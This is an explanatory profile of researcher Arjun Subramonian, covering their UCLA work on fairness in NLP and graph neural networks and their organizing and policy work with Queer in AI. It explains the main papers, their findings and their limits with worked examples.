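# Arjun Subramonian: UCLA research on fairness in machine learning and organizing with Queer in AI

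## Education at UCLA and first research, to 2021

Arjun Subramonian (they/them) is a computer scientist who studies fairness in machine learning, meaning whether a model's errors and benefits fall unequally on different groups of people. They earned a bachelor's degree and a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and later moved to industry research at Meta. For much of that time they also helped organize Queer in AI, a global, decentralized, volunteer-run organization of queer people who work in or study AI. Subramonian has written mathematical papers on how bias arises in models that learn from networks, and has also worked, often with many co-authors, on who gets to decide what counts as bias. Both interests date from their undergraduate years.

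### Undergraduate years

Subramonian's first research at UCLA used optical fibers and deep learning to test whether microbes resist antibiotics. Their personal website lists a 2019 talk at the university on the subject. By the end of 2020 they had turned to fairness. At a workshop of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, they presented a paper that connected the harms AI does to queer and trans people with wider social habits, such as wanting to sort people into categories. Major League Hacking, a student hackathon organization, described this work in its 2021 profile, *Arjun Subramonian, 21*.

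Subramonian has given two reasons for the change. In *Queer Approaches to AI and Computing with Arjun Subramonian*, an interview with The Good Robot during the first year of their doctorate, they said they had come to see at UCLA how often AI models failed people who shared their identity. They also credited Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, whose research showed that commercial face analysis software worked worst for Black women.

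Much of Subramonian's undergraduate work was teaching and organizing. With other students, they started QWER Hacks, which according to MLH was the first LGBTQIA+ hackathon at an American college. As outreach director of a student AI club, they led a team that wrote an introductory course on machine learning and its ethics. The team taught it to pupils at Los Angeles schools that receive federal money because many of their students are poor. Subramonian also became a core organizer of Queer in AI before graduating.

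Subramonian finished their computer science degree summa cum laude in March 2021. The engineering school, UCLA Samueli (2021), named them its Outstanding Bachelor of Science in a year with nearly 2,000 graduates, and UCLA gave them its Chancellor's Service Award the same year. They had also received an honorable mention for undergraduate research, which Subramonian dates to 2020, from the Computing Research Association, a body of North American computing departments and laboratories. Honorable mentions are more common than the school's prize, and 73 of the 105 students the association recognized in its 2021 round received one, according to the University of Maryland's *Two UMD Undergraduates Receive Honorable Mentions in CRA Outstanding Undergraduate Researcher Program*.

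After graduating, Subramonian interned at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, on the team behind AllenNLP, a free software library for language research. AI2 named them an Outstanding Intern of the Year for 2021, an award it had given to three interns the year before (AI2, 2021). Subramonian told The Good Robot that they had also worked on AI ethics at some of the bigger technology companies. They saw an advantage in companies paying people from marginalized communities to study problems that affect those communities, since universities often treat such research as fringe. Even so, in 2021 they planned to earn a doctorate at UCLA and become a professor.

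### Two fields, two advisors

The doctorate combined two fields that usually have separate conferences and specialists. One is graph learning. A graph is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. In a social network, the nodes are people, the links are friendships, and a person's degree is how many friends they have. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that makes predictions about nodes by combining each node's data with that of its neighbors.

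Researchers call the combining step message passing. Suppose a social network's operators want to predict which members would join a running club, using only their friendships and weekly hours of sport. Ana reports 2 hours and has three friends, so her degree is 3. Her friends report 4, 6 and 8 hours. In one round of message passing, a simple GNN replaces her number with the average over herself and her friends, (2 + 4 + 6 + 8) / 4 = 5. Ben also reports 2 hours, but his only friend reports 0, so his number becomes (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The model now treats Ana and Ben differently because of their friends, although they reported the same hours. A second round adds information from friends of friends. Real GNNs apply the same principle to long lists of numbers, and training sets how much weight each number gets.

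That helps when friends do share tastes, but it also raises a fairness problem. People tend to befriend people like themselves, so a GNN can pick up traces of race or gender from the links even if its developers withhold both. Subramonian entered the doctorate wanting to work on a harder version of this problem, in which privacy law prevents researchers from getting the sensitive data they need to check the model's errors group by group. Subramonian already had some experience with GNNs. ML Anthology's *Subramonian, Arjun*, an index of their papers, includes one from the 2021 conference of AAAI, an AI research society, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns before it is given a specific task. The method used motifs, small patterns of links that recur in many graphs, to improve predictions where labeled examples are scarce, as they are for the properties of molecules.

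The other field is natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to analyze and generate human language. NLP models learn from very large collections of text, and fairness researchers study whether these models describe some groups worse than others or work less well for them. Subramonian summed up the whole program to The Good Robot as a study of "how bias emerges from graph structure and natural language phenomena".

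Subramonian's two doctoral advisors at UCLA are Yizhou Sun, a computer scientist who works on learning from graphs, and Kai-Wei Chang, who works on language. Sun co-wrote Subramonian's later papers on GNNs. Chang taught a 2019 conference tutorial, *Bias and Fairness in NLP*, with Mitchell, Prabhakaran and other researchers from Google and the University of Virginia. He was also the last author of the 2021 paper on non-binary gender that Subramonian co-wrote.

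### The AllenNLP fairness module

At AI2, Subramonian began the library's fairness module, a set of tools for finding and reducing bias in language models. They also wrote its manual, *Fairness and Bias Mitigation*. In it they stated the aim of making such tools easy to use for researchers and practitioners at every level, and urged developers to test a model against several definitions of fairness instead of one.

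A developer could use its fairness metrics to check a model's output, for instance whether a classifier's decisions differ between groups, and its bias metrics to check the model's internal representation of words. Most NLP models turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. If the embedding for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he", the model has learned an association from its training text, and a bias metric measures how strong it is.

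The correction tools worked at the same two levels. The documentation page AllenNLP's *bias_mitigators* describes a method with two steps. It starts from a bias direction, a line through the space of embeddings that runs, say, from "he" to "she". The first step, neutralizing, removes from a word such as "nurse" whatever part of its embedding lies along that line. If *w* is the embedding and *b* is the bias direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected embedding is

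*w′* = *w* − (*w* · *b*) *b*

For example, if embeddings had only two dimensions and the bias direction lay along the first, (0.3, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). The second step, equalizing, gives the same length to the embeddings of words that are gendered by definition, such as "he" and "she".

To reduce bias in a model's output, the module offered adversarial training, for which AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator* cites earlier work by Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell. A second model, the adversary, predicts a protected attribute such as gender from the first model's predictions. Training adjusts the first model so that it still performs its task but the adversary does no better than chance.

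The embedding tools handled only binary concepts, so a developer could use them on the contrast between male and female but had no direct way to treat other genders. Subramonian was soon openly skeptical of the whole approach, despite having just built a debiasing toolkit. "I don't think a lot of these de-biassing algorithms actually work," they told The Good Robot in the first year of the doctorate that followed the internship. They objected that comparing a model's scores for men and women leaves out non-binary people. They also thought that a one-time correction ignores how people will use the model, and can make a product seem free of discrimination when it is not. This criticism fit what they and their colleagues were finding about gender at the time.

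### "Harms of Gender Exclusivity"

Those findings were joint work, published in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), which was an oral presentation at EMNLP, a leading NLP conference. Sunipa Dev was the first author, followed by Masoud Monajatipoor, Anaelia Ovalle and Subramonian, who were marked as equal contributors, and then Jeff Phillips of the University of Utah and Chang. Subramonian listed both UCLA and Queer in AI as affiliations.

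Earlier research on gender bias in NLP had mostly compared men with women. Dev and colleagues studied harms to non-binary people, focusing on misgendering and erasure. Misgendering means referring to a person with pronouns or gendered words that are not theirs. Erasure means denying or obscuring non-binary identities, as when software sorts every name into male or female.

They began with a survey of 19 non-binary people who knew something about AI. Respondents tried three kinds of system: one that finds names in text, one that works out which words refer to the same person, and one that translates. For each of the first two, 16 of the 19 could see or imagine a bad outcome for non-binary people, and for translation 17 could. In one example, the AllenNLP demonstration was given the sentences "Alice Smith plays for the soccer team" and "They scored the most goals of any player last season",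 and it linked "they" to the team instead of Alice. In another, a résumé scanner that fails to recognize an unusual chosen name might discard the application. Respondents judged translation the most serious of the three, partly because medical and legal offices might rely on it.

The survey cannot show how often any of this happens, because Dev and colleagues asked only what could go wrong and had very few respondents. All but two respondents identified as white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Dev and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said their main purpose was to find out whether the questionnaire worked.

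The tests on data and models provide stronger evidence. In March 2021, English Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, contained over 15 million uses of "he" and about 4,500 of "xe", a neopronoun (a newer pronoun that some people use in place of he, she or they). Most of those 4,500 referred to an organization called Xe, so the pronoun itself was even rarer. Most uses of "ze", another neopronoun, were a Polish word.

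Dev and colleagues trained GloVe, a method from 2014 that gives each word one fixed embedding, on the Wikipedia text. The nearest neighbors of "he" were words like "his" and "man", while those of "xe" were fragments such as "gtx" and "xf". On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, "man" scored 0.81 with "doctor" and "nonbinary" scored 0.04. The group also used a standard test of whether one set of words lies closer to pleasant terms than another does. Comparing words for binary genders with words for non-binary and trans people gave a score of 0.916, where zero would mean no difference. Among the closest adjectives to "transman" were "dishonest" and "careless". Dev and colleagues describe embeddings of such rare words as unstable, so it is hard to tell how much of the negative tone comes from hostile writing and how much from thin data.

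They tested for misgendering with BERT, a Google model that reads words in context and can fill in a blank. Each test began with a sentence that showed the person's pronoun, such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment", followed by a second sentence with the pronoun missing. They ran the tests with 919 gender-neutral names.

| Pronoun | Uses in English Wikipedia, March 2021 | How often BERT chose the right pronoun |
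|---|---|---|
| he | over 15 million | 86.1% |
| she | 4.8 million | 78.5% |
| they | 4.9 million, many of them plural | 52.1% |
| xe | 4,500 | 0% |
| ze | 7,400 | 0% |

The two zeros were almost inevitable, because BERT's vocabulary did not include "xe" or "ze" as whole words. The figure for "they" is more informative, but the test may overstate the problem because the pattern printed in the paper follows the pronoun with "was", and "they was" is ungrammatical even when "they" refers to one person.

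In another experiment, which avoids that difficulty, Dev and colleagues hid the pronouns in passages and trained two versions of BERT to predict from context whether the missing word was singular or plural. They then tested both on new passages with a plural "they". The version trained with "he" as the singular pronoun got 83.3% right, and the version trained with singular "they" got 67.7%. So BERT captured the singular use of "they" only weakly.

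GloVe and BERT are now old, and none of these percentages describes the chatbots of 2026, but the argument that Dev and colleagues drew from them depends less on the particular models. They warned against the obvious fix of adding a third category to male and female, because survey respondents considered it harmful to lump all non-binary people together, and because a person's gender and pronouns can change. They doubted that developers should represent gender as a set of fixed categories at all. They wanted non-binary people to be involved throughout the development of these systems, including in labeling data, and a way for a human to step in when a system makes a mistake about someone.

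## Organizing and policy work with Queer in AI, 2021 to 2026

Queer in AI began at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, where a group of researchers frustrated by how few queer people were in the field opened a forum on the conference app and met for coffee. They held their first workshop at NeurIPS a year later, as Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021) recount in *Rebuilding Trust*. Subramonian worked with the group on events, sponsorship, research and policy throughout their doctorate, and did nearly all of this work with others.

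### A group without officers

Queer in AI had a president and officers for its first two years. According to *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), a case study by the group's own organizers, it gave up these roles because no person or committee could represent so varied a community and because prominent queer activists often become targets of harassment campaigns. The organizers also lacked time and outside support, and wanted more members to share the work.

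Most planning now happens on the messaging service Slack, in the same channel where members chat about travel and pets. When the case study appeared, only 4 of the 49 active channels were private, to protect personal information. Anyone who joined could read the other channels and volunteer.

Some people still have more influence than others. Volunteers can become core organizers after a year of steady activity. Core organizers train newcomers and settle the few matters that the group cannot discuss openly. The group also pays a few administrators, who serve for one year. When The Good Robot introduced Subramonian as a core organizer, the term meant long and active service, not that they held an office or ran the organization.

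Subramonian held formal posts at the conferences where Queer in AI works. They list serving as accessibility chair at NAACL, an NLP conference, in 2022 and as affinity workshops chair at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023. Affinity workshops are events run by groups such as Queer in AI and Black in AI. In 2023 they also chaired a day on equity, diversity and inclusion at KDD, a data mining conference. In 2024 they were socials chair at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, and outreach chair at LoG, a conference on graph learning.

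### The break with Google

On May 10, 2021, Queer in AI, Black in AI, and Widening NLP, a group that promotes diversity in language research, ended their sponsorship relationships with Google. In a joint statement, the groups condemned the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team, and of April Christina Curley, a recruiter (Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP, 2021). The Next Web (2021) reported that the groups said they could not reconcile Google's conduct with their missions until the company addressed the harm.

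Google maintained that Gebru had resigned and had not been fired, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. A Google executive had turned down an offer from her and written that her employment should end sooner than her own email suggested. FAccT's executive committee had reacted similarly to the three groups, deciding that Google's sponsorship of its 2021 conference would not serve its community, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*.

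Another reason Subramonian gave The Good Robot was that Google Scholar, the company's search engine for academic papers, continued to list some trans authors under their former names, a practice known as deadnaming. Subramonian said Google had resisted letting authors change their own names because it wanted to keep records accurate. Google proposed a tool that would update a name once the publisher had changed it. Subramonian objected that publishers respond slowly and that the process would force trans authors to keep explaining their past to strangers, which could endanger them.

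The decision cost Queer in AI $20,000 a year, but the group still received money from DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company as Google. The accounts that Ovalle and colleagues published show $20,000 from DeepMind in each of 2021 and 2022, about a quarter of the group's corporate sponsorship in 2022. The organizers could defend the distinction because the dismissals took place at Google, not DeepMind, but the group still depended on the technology industry it criticized.

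### Outside checks and a share in the design

That October, Subramonian and four other organizers (Ashwin, William Agnew, Umut Pajaro and Hetvi Jethwani) wrote *Rebuilding Trust* as equal contributors. It set out what they thought AI would need to earn trust.

In 2015 Google software labeled Black people as gorillas. The error was widely condemned, but in 2021 Facebook software labeled videos of Black men as "primates". Ashwin and colleagues conclude from such failures that the industry cannot regulate itself. They want developers to publish standard descriptions of their data and models so that independent groups can test the systems, both before and after release. But many such groups rely on volunteers or on money from the companies they monitor, so outside checks also require independent funding.

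Testing a finished product comes too late for some problems, so Ashwin and colleagues also call for participatory design, in which the people affected by a technology help design it. These co-designers should share in decisions and be able to change or stop a project. Developers should pay them and explain the risks before asking for consent. Otherwise, the organizers warn, a company can take people's knowledge and use their involvement as publicity.

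They do not think participation can fix every system. In 2018, Stanford researchers tried to show that a neural network could detect sexual orientation from photographs better than people could. Ashwin and colleagues reply that sexuality is fluid and that no human or machine can read it from a face, so advice from queer participants could not make such a detector valid. A government could also use the detector to persecute people, whether or not it worked.

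Their proposals conflict over data. An auditor who wants to know whether a system makes more errors for queer people has to know who is queer, but a record of that can put people in danger. Leaving out names offers little protection. Ashwin and colleagues cite an estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. They would have users opt in before sharing data and have developers omit gender unless users agree to its use for a specific purpose. This protects privacy but makes some of the outside checks harder.

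*Rebuilding Trust* argues from examples rather than an experiment. The examples show that companies released faulty systems, but they cannot show that co-design would have caught the faults.

### Aid, conferences and admitted failings

The case study two years later contains more evidence, mostly about the group's own programs. By then Queer in AI had about 870 members in more than 47 countries. In its 2021–22 survey of 252 people, 77% said a lack of community had been an obstacle to their career in AI, and 74% named a lack of role models. On average, members rated how welcome they felt at AI conferences 3.38 out of 5, while queer attendees gave the group's own workshops 4.16. Since the organizers reached people through Slack, their events and their website, the survey probably missed many who had left the field or had not felt welcome in the group.

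The largest program pays application fees for graduate school. A round of applications can cost over $1,000, including tests and transcripts, and some queer applicants have lost their families' financial support. The organizers ask for little paperwork and do not try to judge who deserves help.

| Academic year | Recipients | Total aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 31 | $16,689 |
| 2021/22 | 81 | $70,607 |
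| 2022/23 (incomplete) | 48 | $40,476 |

Of these 160 recipients, 46 answered a feedback survey. More than half of them said the aid allowed them to take admissions tests, and 40% said it kept them from skipping groceries or bills. Most said they could apply to more programs, around six on average. The answers show that recipients needed the aid, but not how many were admitted or would have been without it. Ovalle and colleagues also acknowledge that the program sends donated money to wealthy universities and testing companies whose fees the group opposes.

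Much of the organizers' work at conferences involved ordinary software. When meetings moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic, registration systems required legal names, which could expose trans attendees, and chat programs blocked words such as "queer" and "lesbian". The organizers helped conferences fix these problems and wrote a guide, though they say few conferences adopted it. They had more success with a program that compares a paper's citations with online databases and flags outdated author names. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, added it to the system that handles final versions of papers. Members also trained professors and teaching assistants at UCLA to include queer students in their classes.

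Before the 2022 EMNLP conference in Abu Dhabi, its organizers asked Queer in AI to approve their safety measures. The group refused, partly because it did not think it could speak for all queer people.

Ovalle and colleagues are frank about what the group does badly:

- Experienced organizers still hold considerable power, and newcomers can find it hard to see how decisions come about.
- Every activity requires English, and meeting times suit Europe and the Americas better than much of Asia.
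- In a survey of organizers, 70% said they did not have enough time, and only 25% had received recognition from a boss or advisor.
- Only one organizer can send PayPal payments, and the head of oSTEM, the parent organization, must send every wire transfer.

The payment rules show how outside institutions can undermine a decentralized structure. PayPal works poorly in China, India and many African countries, so members there wait longest for money, even though the group says it wants to serve them first.

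The case study won a best paper award at FAccT in 2023. It has 49 authors, so its views are those of the organizers as a group. Subramonian is listed second, but most of the list is alphabetical by first name, so that position does not indicate a larger share of the work.

### Policy work

The organizers also took their survey results to government. They wrote to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, and criticized it for leaving LGBTQIA+ people out of its diversity mission and its surveys of the scientific workforce. They offered to help write questions on sexual orientation and gender identity that would protect respondents' privacy. The group objected to collecting data about queer people without consent or safeguards, but not to counting them in general.

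In 2023 Subramonian took part in Queer in AI's briefing to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the US president. Subramonian also lists a Ford Foundation research grant for Queer in AI that year. *Rebuilding Trust* called for independent funding, and a foundation grant is closer to that than sponsorship by an AI company.

Subramonian co-wrote two papers that continued this work. *Bound by the Bounty* concerns what queer people want from bounties, which reward outsiders for finding harms in AI systems. Testing by outsiders is not independent if the company being tested sets the rules and prizes. *Challenges to Grassroots Organization Engagement with AI Policy* was an oral presentation at a workshop. Ovalle and colleagues had already described some obstacles from experience. Even conferences, which were much closer to the group than any government, sometimes changed their procedures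 only after organizers threatened to withdraw Queer in AI events.

Subramonian also spoke to a wider policy audience in June 2024, on a podcast by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization. The episode, *Creating queer inclusive research and experiences in AI* (Turner Lee, Subramonian and Korpan, 2024), was about the problems that new technologies pose for LGBTQIA+ people. For example, according to Brookings's summary, AI systems often classify LGBTQIA+ people's posts as inappropriate or harmful, which makes it harder for them to communicate.

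### What NLP research has covered

In 2026, *Queer NLP* surveyed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, to examine how well the field had dealt with such problems. Nineteen researchers affiliated with Queer in AI wrote the paper, with Sabine Weber as first author and Subramonian as one of 18 equal contributors.

They searched it for words such as "queer", "lesbian" and "transgender", which returned 3,864 entries. Many were duplicates, and others were irrelevant, including papers by people named Gay. After reading through the results, they kept 55 papers. They then added papers they knew of or found through other search engines, and 19 from ACL's 2025 conference, for a final set of 86. One person read and classified each paper. A second person checked 11 of them and agreed with about 90% of the judgments.

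Twenty-five papers, about 30% of the set, covered pronouns. Most of these examined how systems fail when a pronoun is rare in their training text, as Dev and colleagues had done in 2021. Another 12 papers, about 14%, covered slurs and identity terms. Systems often flag a harmless sentence because it contains the word "gay", yet miss hostile sentences without such words. About three quarters of the papers considered English, and few involved queer people in developing or evaluating the methods, including only 3 of the 15 papers on detecting hate speech and toxic language.

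Weber and colleagues found that most papers identify bias in existing systems without correcting it. They placed only two papers in their category for reducing bias in language models. In one, researchers had a model identify words that made a description less respectful and then rewrite the sentence without them. In the other, researchers further trained a model on text that reversed common stereotypes. Weber and colleagues add that developers rarely adopt such methods, so researchers keep finding similar faults in each new model.

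The count of two somewhat understates the practical work. Papers in other categories presented better datasets, and some presented software that rewrites text in gender-inclusive language. The survey's figures also cover only the ACL Anthology, and Weber and colleagues found more constructive work elsewhere, including contests at Spanish workshops to detect hopeful and supportive messages for queer people.

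### Is bias a technical problem?

Subramonian's doubts about debiasing algorithms, expressed to The Good Robot, were part of a broader argument. Subramonian said researchers tend to define bias as a gap between two groups' scores because numbers are easy to compare. This definition overlooks people whose language the model does not include and people who cannot afford the computing power to train their own models. Closing the gap also does not repair past harm.

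Subramonian preferred to ask who suffers harm and why. They answered that a few powerful companies control the development of AI. Subramonian wanted communities to have computing power for their own benefit, and said the eventual solution would involve "destroying capitalism, destroying big corporations". In the same interview, Subramonian, who later joined Meta, said they did not expect to change a company from the inside, although they thought talking to colleagues had changed how a few of them did research.

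Ovalle and colleagues give an example that supports part of this case. A social network can recommend new contacts without regard to users' identities, which is fair by one mathematical definition. But many queer people go online to find others like themselves, and this system would make that harder and could connect them with hostile users. Better code would not help, because the system already does what its designers wanted and the goal is wrong.

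Technical work does help with other harms. Queer in AI's own citation checker is one useful example. Researchers can also measure bias with the help of the people it affects. For *WinoQueer* (2023), Felkner and colleagues used a large survey of queer people to collect the stereotypes that harm them. They turned these into pairs of sentences, such as "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful", and tested which sentence a language model assigned a higher probability. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) similarly draws on a survey of more than 100 German-speaking queer people. Both tests compare numbers, which Subramonian criticized researchers for doing, but queer people helped decide what the tests should measure.

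Subramonian's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that technical fixes are incomplete than as a reason to expect little from them. If software gets someone's name or pronoun wrong, that person can supply the right one and a developer can make the software use it, but no such correction exists for a system that guesses sexuality from a photograph. The call to do away with large companies goes well beyond this evidence. A community that trained its own model on the same web text would probably find that the model had many of the same stereotypes, and would still need technical methods to reduce them.

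## Doctoral research on bias in graph neural networks, 2022 to 2024

As a doctoral student, Subramonian was first author of three papers about people who have few links in a network or gaps in their records. One is about filling in missing data, another about recommending new contacts, and the third about why graph neural networks make more mistakes on poorly connected nodes.

In the running club example, the GNN took a plain average over a person and her friends. Many methods instead divide what passes between two people by √(*d*₁ × *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their degrees. This symmetric scaling tends to give people with few links smaller numbers, and it causes problems in each of the papers.

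### Filling in missing data

Imputation fills gaps in a dataset with estimates, which on a network can come from a person's neighbors. Subramonian, Chang and Sun (2022), in *On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs*, asked whether this method can make two groups look more different than they are. Marginalized people often have more gaps in their records, partly because they are more reluctant to share data and partly because collectors overlook them.

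Their example is a network of six job applicants, three disabled and three not, with links between people whose work experience is similar. All six have worked for five years, but the figure is missing for the disabled applicants. A standard method called Feature Propagation fills in 5 years for one of them and 4.33 for the other two. Plain averaging would have given all three 5 years, but Feature Propagation scales values symmetrically by number of links, and those two applicants have fewer links than the pair who connect the groups. A hiring model trained on these numbers could learn to reject disabled applicants because they falsely appear to have less experience.

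Subramonian and colleagues call the gap between the two groups' average values the discrimination risk. Here it is about 0.45 years, while the true gap is zero. They proved limits on how differently a model can treat the two groups, and these limits rise with the discrimination risk. They also showed that the gap can persist through many rounds of averaging when few links join the groups, because each group then averages mostly over its own members.

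Their remedy checks the gap after every round. If the gap exceeds the user's chosen limit, the algorithm shifts the estimates just enough to meet it.

This partly worked on artificial networks of 1,000 nodes. After ordinary Feature Propagation, a simple linear classifier could identify a node's group from its data 81% of the time. When the group averages were forced to be equal, that fell to 60%, where chance is 50%. A small neural network was still right 70% of the time, so equal averages do not remove every trace of group membership. The estimates also became less accurate, with error rising from 0.98 to 1.18 on a scale where filling in every missing value with zero gives 1. A related method that also adjusts the known values raised the error only to 1.01.

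On two real credit networks, of 1,000 and 30,000 people, the algorithm did not make models fairer, and on the larger one it seemed to make the GNN less fair. Subramonian and colleagues reported this in the paper's introduction and left the cause for future work. One likely reason is that there was little bias to correct, since on the smaller network, with ordinary imputation, the models' rates of favorable predictions for men and women differed by at most about 6 percentage points. Neither network was actually missing data, so the researchers hid values at random, which may not resemble how people withhold data.

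The algorithm also requires data on everyone's group, and Subramonian had started the doctorate hoping to study cases where researchers lack that information. Others have since studied this problem. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) starts from the observation that disadvantaged people may withhold such data for fear of discrimination. *FairGE* (2026) reports that its method gives fairer results on social networks with missing data than methods that generate the missing values.

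Subramonian and colleagues believed they were the first to study how imputation on graphs affects fairness, but *Impact Of Missing Data Imputation On The Fairness And Accuracy* (2022), a six-dataset study from the same autumn, made a similar claim. The usefulness of this kind of imputation is also in doubt. *Propagate and Inject* (Um, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it often fills a feature with nearly identical values, which contribute very little to a model's performance. That finding is consistent with the error scores near 1.

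### Recommendations that favor the popular

Social networks and academic search tools use GNNs for link prediction, which scores pairs of people or papers by how likely they are to be linked. The tools then recommend the pairs with the highest scores. Most fairness research on link prediction had compared links within a group to links between groups. *Networked Inequality* (Subramonian, Sagun and Sun, 2023), which appeared at ICML in 2024, instead examined who benefits within a single group.

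They studied the graph convolutional network, a common GNN that uses symmetric scaling. In a close-knit group with few outside links, a few rounds of message passing give all members lists of numbers in nearly the same proportions. The lists then differ mainly in magnitude, which grows with the square root of a person's degree, or number of links, within the group. The model scores a pair by multiplying their two lists, so the score is roughly proportional to √(*d*₁ × *d*₂). For any researcher, a colleague with 16 links therefore scores about twice as high as one with 4, even if their work is equally relevant.

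Preferential attachment, or "rich get richer", is the tendency of new links to go to well-connected nodes. It becomes a fairness problem when some social groups are better connected than others. In the paper's illustration, men in computer science have an average of 3 collaborators in the field and women have 1.25, so the model recommends men more often. If people follow its recommendations, the gap grows.

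The researchers compared the formula with trained models on ten real networks. It predicted the scores well on most of them, but less well for pairs with few links or dissimilar data. For GNNs that use plain averaging, the theory implied that popularity would not matter, but in the tests it did. This is probably because the theory's margin of error grows with the ratio of the highest degree to the lowest, which is very large in social networks.

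Subramonian and colleagues measure unfairness as the difference between the average score for links between a woman and any computer scientist and the same average for men. They deliberately left out whether the predicted links are correct, because a model can be equally accurate for everyone and still send most recommendations to popular people. But the measure compares only averages, so a model could score well by recommending a few very popular women.

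Their remedy multiplies this difference by a weight that the developer sets and adds the result, as a penalty, to the quantity that training minimizes. The table shows results for the symmetric model with no penalty and with the largest weight they tried. Accuracy here is the chance that the model ranks a real link above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Network | Unfairness, no penalty | Unfairness, with penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty |
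|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA social network | 0.013 | 0.000 | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| Academic citations | 0.145 | 0.072 | 0.778 | 0.741 |
| German credit | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.912 | 0.876 |

The penalty at least halved the unfairness in each of these cases and lowered accuracy by up to 0.04. With plain averaging, however, it raised unfairness on the credit network from 0.015 to 0.029. The penalty also requires retraining the model. For models that are already trained, Subramonian and colleagues suggested reducing each score according to the two people's degrees, but they did not test this.

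They also did not follow a network over time, so the paper shows that the scores are biased but not that inequality grows as a result. *How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) addresses that question and argues that a recommender can look fair at the start yet amplify bias as the network changes. Marey, Perez and colleagues extended the work in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026) by generating thousands of artificial networks. They found that the fairness of link prediction depends on many features of a network's structure, even when the tendency of similar people to connect stays constant. They cite the degree gaps that Subramonian's group studied as one such feature.

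### Why GNNs fail poorly connected nodes

GNNs usually classify well-connected nodes more accurately than poorly connected ones, which researchers call degree bias. For instance, a GNN that sorts papers by topic is more likely to misclassify those with few citations. Subramonian, Jian Kang (then at the University of Rochester) and Sun investigated why this happens in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias* (2024).

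They began with 38 earlier papers on the subject and found 11 different explanations. The most common, in 21 papers, was that a node with few neighbors receives too little information or too much noise. Seven papers argued that well-connected nodes dominate training. Some explanations conflicted. According to three papers, the model's representations of well-connected nodes (the lists of numbers it computes for them) cluster tightly around the center of their class, while another held that they vary more. Only three of the 38 papers had a theory that directly linked a node's number of neighbors to the model's error on that node.

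Subramonian and colleagues built theirs from a general fact about averages and scatter. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. Take the wrong label's score minus the right label's, and call this the score gap, so that a negative gap means a correct answer. The gap varies because the data attached to nodes vary. If it is negative on average, then

chance of error ≤ 1 / (1 + *R*)

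where *R* is the square of the average gap divided by the gap's variance. A large *R* means that the model usually favors the right label by a wide margin compared with the scatter. This holds for any classifier, not only GNNs.

The next step connects *R* to the network. It uses random walks, which start at the node and follow a randomly chosen link at each step. Two quantities matter:

- **Prediction homogeneity** is the average score gap of the nodes where walks of a given length end. It is strongly negative when the surrounding nodes look to the model like members of the right class.
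- **Collision probability** is the chance that two walks of the same length end at the same node. It is low when the neighborhood is large and varied.

For a simplified GNN with plain averaging and *L* layers, or rounds of message passing, they proved that

*R* ≥ *H*² / (*M* × (*L* + 1) × *C*)

*H* is the prediction homogeneity and *C* the collision probability, each summed over walks of 0 to *L* steps. *M* caps the variance that any one node's data can contribute.

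Suppose there is one layer, *H* is −2 and *M* is 1. A walk of no steps always ends where it began, so its collision probability is 1. With one link, two walks of one step must also meet, so *C* is 1 + 1 = 2. With ten links, they meet one time in ten, so *C* is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

| Links | *C* | *R* is at least | Chance of error is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 / (1 × 2 × 2) = 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.50 |
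| 10 | 1.1 | 4 / (1 × 2 × 1.1) = 1.82 | 1 / 2.82 = 0.35 |

The intuition is the same as in the running club example, where Ben has only one friend. An unusual friend can mislead the model about him, while an average over ten friends is steadier. The benefit levels off, though, and the bound in this example never falls below a third however many links the node has. The kind of neighbor can matter more than the number. If *H* were −3, the node with one link would have an error bound of 0.31, lower than that of the node with ten links in the table.

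The theory gives a similar bound for symmetric scaling but a different mechanism. Under plain averaging, the representations of poorly connected nodes have about the same center as those of other nodes but more scatter, so more of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary between classes. Under symmetric scaling, the representations of poorly connected nodes have less scatter but lie closer to the boundary. This helps settle the conflict in the earlier literature. The representations of well-connected nodes can vary more, but their distance from the boundary grows in the same proportion, so the extra variation does not cause the bias.

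Symmetric scaling also limits how much each training step can change the model's error on a node. This limit grows with the square root of the node's degree, so the model may learn more slowly about poorly connected nodes. The effect matters most when the training run has to be short.

### What the proof leaves open

The abstract says the paper proves that well-connected nodes "tend to have a lower probability of misclassification", which is stronger than what the inequalities establish. They give only an upper bound on each node's error, and the true error can be far below it. In the example, both bounds would still hold if the node with one link had a true error rate of 5% and the node with ten links had a rate of 30%. Proving that the first node does worse would also require a lower bound on its error. Subramonian and colleagues say that such a bound is impossible without further assumptions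 about how the scores vary.

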